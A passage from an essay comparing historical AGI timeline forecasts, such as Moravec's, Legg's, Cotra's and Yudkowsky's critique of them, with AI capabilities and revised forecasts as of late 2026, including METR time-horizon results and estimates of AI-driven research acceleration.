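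Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach in a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to graph, but nobody knows how to graph the other two.

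As knowledge grows, AGI needs less computing power, and it becomes possible once the rising supply meets that need. The brain gives one figure for the computing power needed, but for a mind built by evolution. Yudkowsky thinks this figure is almost no help in predicting how much engineers will need in a particular year.

He compared the argument with one about energy. Nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts, because people see at once that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought brains and chips used computation just as differently, and that forecasters missed this only because they knew less about computation than about energy.

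This goes too far, because the performance of neural networks rises fairly predictably with training compute, regardless of how much energy the training uses. Computation is therefore a better guide than power consumption. But the scaling laws only relate neural networks to each other, so they can't be used to place a brain on the curve.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption that better methods halve the required computing power every two to three years. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of around 50 between 2006, when researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers, and 2021. Anyone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power could then have matched the neural networks of 2021. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false.

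He was right about this. Halving every two to three years gives a factor of 13 to 45 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, far below Gundlach's 7,000. As an example of how methods might improve, he described mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, but he doubted that they would lead anywhere. They have since become common. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

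### The replies

In the most popular reply, Shulman argued that forecasters should pay most attention to computing power, because the amount available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, but the boom had come when developers were using about as much computing power as he would have expected.

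The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a gap in the argument about growth. A constant number of researchers still makes discoveries every year, so knowledge can grow quickly even if the workforce doesn't. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing power would let the search methods of old chess programs match AlphaGo, or let ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

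Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that each method improves with computing power only over a certain range, and that new methods mainly extend this range, letting developers keep benefiting from hardware. This view fits the later results on transformers. But Kosoy doubted that the relation between computing power and performance would stay smooth across very different methods.

Shulman's claim about the amount of computing power is easier to check. The forum post *On AI and Compute* suggests that human-level AI would need about 18 to 300 years of a brain's computation, and takes Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures as good starting points. The table shows when training runs first reached those amounts, according to Epoch's data.

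| Estimate of the brain | 18 years of computation (FLOP) | First run above it | 300 years of computation (FLOP) | First run above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ per second (Moravec, 1988) | 5.7 × 10²¹ | Google's translation network, 2016 | 9.5 × 10²² | AlphaStar, 2019 |
| 10¹⁶ per second (Kurzweil) | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, 2023 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Grok 3, 2025 |

The period from 2016 to 2025 covers most of the rise of modern AI, which supports Shulman. Faster growth also made errors in the brain estimate less important. At the pace of Moore's law, computing power would have taken 15 to 20 years to grow by the difference between Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures, but developers achieved that growth in about six. Shulman also argued that when investment increases computing power by many orders of magnitude in a decade, a forecaster who doesn't know how much is required should put a lot of probability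 on that decade.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Several people said that Yudkowsky had misread him, as *Mind Children* gives that year only for hardware. gwern replied that Moravec thought researchers needed the hardware before serious work could begin. Christiano thought the passage implied that AI would have large effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised a failing argument between 1988 and 1998.

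Christiano also objected more generally that Yudkowsky had called brain-based forecasting a trick that never works, but hadn't named a method that had worked better. Christiano thought Moravec's forecast had done fairly well compared with others of its time. Yudkowsky's answer was that nobody can predict when such things will happen until they are very close, but this leaves people who must plan ahead with nothing to use.

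Cannell agreed with Shulman about hardware and Moravec. He also granted that Cotra had spread her probability over too many poorly supported requirements. Since he thought chips would soon match the brain, he saw algorithms as the main remaining uncertainty. In a longer reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, he argued that networks trained on human writing come to think in fairly human ways. If so, the brain is a better guide to AI than Yudkowsky allowed.

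### What the participants said later

Yudkowsky admitted some of his own mistakes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In 1999, as a teenager, he had given 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He also wrote that AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made him regret how he had argued with Hanson about whether AI systems would generalise and scale without much subject-specific tinkering. He had meant to describe the least that AI would do, but felt he had forgotten this.

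gwern changed sides. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, gwern recalled reading Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and finding their view ludicrous. Good algorithms seemed to require deep insight, and buying a supercomputer wouldn't make one appear. Following Legg's blog didn't remove these doubts, but AlexNet and the results that came after it did. In 2020 gwern wrote a well-known essay arguing that neural networks would keep becoming more general as developers made them larger.

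In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged the premises of Cotra's report "impressively correct" but said its conclusion put AGI about twenty years too late. AGI had not arrived, so he was comparing the report with newer forecasts. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

Her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress could explain most of an error that size. If better methods halve the required computing power every two to three years, a thousandfold reduction takes 20 to 30 years. If they halve it every 5 to 14 months, the same reduction takes 4 to 12 years. Yudkowsky had identified the weakest number in the report. He thought the method was beyond repair, but Alexander's verdict suggests that a better number would have helped a great deal.

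### Whether hardware was enough, or even necessary

If hardware were enough, capable AI should have appeared soon after there were machines fast enough to run it. The PC that Legg described in 2009 already matched Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, but capable AI did not soon follow. The obvious defense of the hardware view is that training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it. Training GPT-3 on that PC would have taken nearly a thousand years.

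The excuse doesn't cover supercomputers. IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia was running by 2012, and at full speed it could have done GPT-3's training in

3.1 × 10²³ / 2 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about six months. At realistic efficiency it might have taken well over a year. The machine's owners used it to simulate nuclear weapons, and the transformer was still five years away.

Legg's forecast of an impressive proto-AGI by the end of 2019 gives a similar result. Gato, the system that came closest to his description, took 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP to train in 2022. DeepMind had already used 27 times as much by October 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. The company therefore had enough computing power to train Gato before Legg's deadline, and something else delayed it.

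More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model today either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it didn't seem much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

Nobody knows how much hardware was necessary. Training GPT-4 with the methods of 2023 would have taken Sequoia 33 years, so in practice it required larger machines. But training gpt-oss-20b, which is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics, would have taken Sequoia about ten and a half months. The computing power needed for a given ability has fallen as knowledge has grown, as Yudkowsky said it would. Still, no general language model has been trained with anything close to as little computing power as AlexNet, so a large amount was probably necessary.

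The evidence best supports a third role for hardware, which Legg had also described in 2009. It let researchers test more ideas. The basic design of AlexNet dates from the 1980s. Krizhevsky could train a version in about six days. Legg had read that ordinary processors were about a hundred times slower at such work, and at that speed each attempt would have taken more than a year and a half. Fast hardware wasn't the only change, since researchers had also recently collected over a million labelled photographs for the contest.

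Companies still use much of their computing power this way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs make up a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. It draws on evidence that emerged when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need experiments to be sure of a method before they commit to a long and expensive run.

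The transformer is a partial exception. Google's first version took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train in 2017, about 16 times as much as AlexNet and less than some university groups had used on image networks three years earlier. So researchers had enough computing power to train one years before they thought of it. But they would have had less reason to prefer it, because at that size its advantage over the LSTM was much smaller than it later became.

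## The forecast dates compared with AI in 2026

Most of the dates people gave in 2009 and 2011 are still in the future. The median date from AGI-09 is 14 years away, and the median from the forum's 2011 survey is 54 years away. Only Legg's most likely year, 2025, has passed.

People also disagree on how to tell whether human-level AI exists. By September 2026 executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that it did, and Legg called this premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg had himself predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it arrived. Under the test he proposes, as The Decoder describes it, a system must do every cognitive task that people typically do, and teams of people with full access to its workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

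Even an undisputed arrival date wouldn't show whether a forecaster's probabilities were right. The curve fitted to Legg's 2009 figures gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so either outcome would be consistent with it. Checking his judgement would take many forecasts like this one.

The forum's 2012 survey included a check of this kind, though not on AI. Respondents guessed the year the mathematician Thomas Bayes was born and stated how confident they were of being within 20 years. Of the 118 people who were about 50% confident, only 17% were right. Many of them probably made the same wrong guess, so this is weaker evidence than 118 separate questions would be. It is still a reason not to take members' confidence about AI at face value.

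### What the newest systems can do

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes informal tests of Fable. The blogger asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that ran on the first try. It also designed a business that reads the agendas of 201 local governments and tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects are coming up.

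The blogger defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and judged that Fable "almost" qualified. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which make up most of the work in most jobs.

The most striking claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude and published on 20 November. It was over 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of technical checks a week later, and the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not yet accepted it. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000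 lines. If mathematicians accept it, AI will have supplied much of the kind of insight whose timing Armstrong and Sotala thought nobody could predict.

Separate feats like these are hard to compare with a forecast of general ability. The best-known general measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra, whose 2020 report used the brain to forecast AI, now works at METR. In January 2026 the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, and she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her guess already felt much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

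She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimated how long a person would need. Opus 4.6 could also do nearly everything in the set, so the set couldn't show how far the model's abilities went beyond it. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if fifty 32-hour tasks were added, having two people do each one would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and cost over $1 million.

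METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

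Doublings can also differ in difficulty even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forum members had the same problem with Elo points in 2010, when they tried to decide whether each doubling of computing power produced an equal gain.

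On 20 November METR published a new set of results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

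This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. In Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis points out that models also don't update what they know after a new experience, lose track of information during long tasks and still make basic errors in logic.

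### Real research work

Ramez Naam, a writer who follows AI forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He says test designers prefer tasks a computer can mark, while real work is much messier. He relies mostly on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the share of real research tasks that the company's agents completed without help. An agent here is a model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself.

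| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February, but eight months later OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. The models and tasks differed, so the size of the gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real ones is uncertain, but Naam is clearly right that it exists.

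He also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than forecasters expected. The table suggests faster progress at lower success rates. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability had more than doubled in seven months. Agents therefore seem to sometimes succeed at longer tasks before they become reliable at shorter ones. A company can use an unreliable agent, but it still has to employ someone to check the results.

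Agents' success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle to plan experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain errors that people need a lot of effort to fix.

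### How much AI speeds up AI research

These abilities matter for the dates because AI that helps with research can bring better AI sooner. The best evidence of the size of this effect comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data and interview staff between August and October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports the main finding, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

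The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR made different assumptions about how hard the tests were, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

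METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, AI by itself multiplies the rate of progress by

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The rest would come from things like hiring and better data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. Hardware could still have driven much of the underlying progress, since Anthropic was still adding computing power.

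Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls. Some said they worked up to 12 times faster with the latest model, though researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments. METR gave these answers very little weight.

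Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to NDTV, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the effect was hard to quantify precisely.

People with good access also disagree about whether this counts as a dangerous speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It is also too early to tell whether the faster-than-exponential growth that rwallace asked for in 2010 has begun. The rise from 15 points a year to 29 could be the start of it, or progress could settle at the new rate.

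### Forecasts in late 2026

The METR report changed several prominent forecasts within a week. The table lists some current forecasts and the event each forecaster is predicting.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, September 2026 | "Minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, which Google DeepMind defines as having the cognitive abilities of the human brain | 2028 or 2029 |
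| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI researcher so good that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | The same AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

Legg's forecast has hardly moved since 2009, when his figures implied a median of about 2027. But keeping the same date as it gets closer means becoming more optimistic about the years that remain. If Legg had kept his 2009 curve and learned only that AGI had not arrived by September 2026, he should have given about a 28% chance of its arriving by the end of 2028. His 50% for that date implies that AI's progress since 2009 impressed him more than he had expected. Inc. Russia reported after the Riemann proof that he had raised the figure to 65%, but gave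 no source.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, made the largest change. In April 2026 its members were forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. By August they were less satisfied with time horizons as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

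In November they turned to the superhuman researcher in the table. Eli Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in their assumptions, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

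Their earliest date, February 2027, came from their own computer model. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues kept the model, discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, and took the median of the rest. This is reasonable if the model is sound. But if an event was very unlikely under a model and happens anyway, the model may be wrong, and the few futures that survive may be among its least realistic. They suspected this too, and listed possible errors in the model without settling on one. The simpler extrapolations deserve more weight, and they give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, provided that METR is right about Anthropic.

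In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier but worries that some are overreacting. In his view, METR's report should not have surprised anyone who believed the companies, which had been describing the same speed-up for months. He finds 2027 quite possible but not the most likely outcome, since the record is noisy and small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration either.

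None of these forecasters is neutral. Legg and Hassabis founded an AI company, and the AI Futures Project is known for predicting a sudden takeoff. They are as unusual a group as the people who attended AGI-09.

Individuals like Lifland are easier to follow than the forum as a whole. More than half the respondents to the forum's 2012 survey had not taken the 2011 survey, so newcomers could again account for any change in the median.

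### The old forecasts so far

The next table compares the old forecast dates with the end of 2026. Kruel interviewed AI researchers by email for the forum, and Legg gave his 2011 figures in one of these interviews. The dates for these interviews come from *A summary of AI surveys* (Grace, 2015).

| Forecast | Event | Median date | Chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 (fitted curve) | Roughly human-level AGI | 2027 | about 50% |
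| Legg, 2011 interview (fitted curve) | Human-level AI | 2028 | about 45% |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AI passes a Turing test | 2040 | about 22% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, January 2011 | Human-level AI | 2050 | under 10% |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–2012 | Human-level AI | 2035 | about 14% |
| Less Wrong, 2009 | Singularity | 2067 | unknown |
| Less Wrong, 2011 | Singularity | 2080 | unknown |

The last column's figures for AGI-09 and Kruel's interviews are based on an assumed straight-line rise in probability between the dates people gave. At AGI-09, the probability rose from 10% in 2020 to 50% in 2040, or two percentage points a year, which gives 10% + 6 × 2% = 22% by 2026. Each person in the forum's surveys was asked for only one year, so those surveys give no probabilities.

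Legg's 2009 curve gave about a 50% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2026, and the AGI-09 forecast gave about 78%. If it has not arrived by then, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should favour AGI-09 by about 61% to 39%. That is a small shift after 17 years, and the calculation assumes that both forecasts were about the same event. If a current model could pass as human in the hour-long conversation that the AGI-09 organisers had in mind, the typical AGI-09 participant was too pessimistic about the Turing test, whether or not human-level AI has arrived.

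Grace noticed that most surveys up to 2013 that asked for several dates put the 50% point between 2040 and 2050. She thought this was probably because people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. Seven surveys that agree are therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent estimates would be.

### If it arrives in 2028, in 2045 or after 2080

If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg's forecast will have been almost exactly right. The AGI-09 participants won't have been far off either, since they gave it roughly a 26% chance by then. The Future of Humanity Institute's respondents gave it a 10% chance by that year. Shulman's 2013 median, near the end of the century, would be more than fifty years too late, though he had called it unstable. A forum member who answered 2080 could point out that the question was about the Singularity. To keep that date, they would have to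 explain why human-level AI would need another half-century to transform the world when weaker AI may already be speeding up research by a factor of 1.7.

An arrival in 2045 would fit the AGI-09 participants' forecasts very well, because it is just after their median. It would count strongly against Legg's first forecast, since the curve fitted to it leaves only about 2% for 2045 or later, and he would have to concede that Shulman was right to question his narrow range. He could still defend his 2011 answers, which leave about 14% for the same period. People who in 2026 thought 2027 likely would have the most to explain. They would need to show what stopped AI from speeding up its own development, such as a lack of judgement in the models, a shortage of chips, or a deliberate pause, which most of them had excluded from their forecasts.

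If AI arrived after 2080, that would count against nearly everyone's forecast. Legg's 2009 curve gives this about one chance in 50,000, and even his 2011 answers give it less than 2%. The AGI-09 participants had put 90% on a machine passing the Turing test by 2075. The forum members' 2011 median of 2080 was for the Singularity, which can't come before the AI that causes it, so the typical member would also have been too early.
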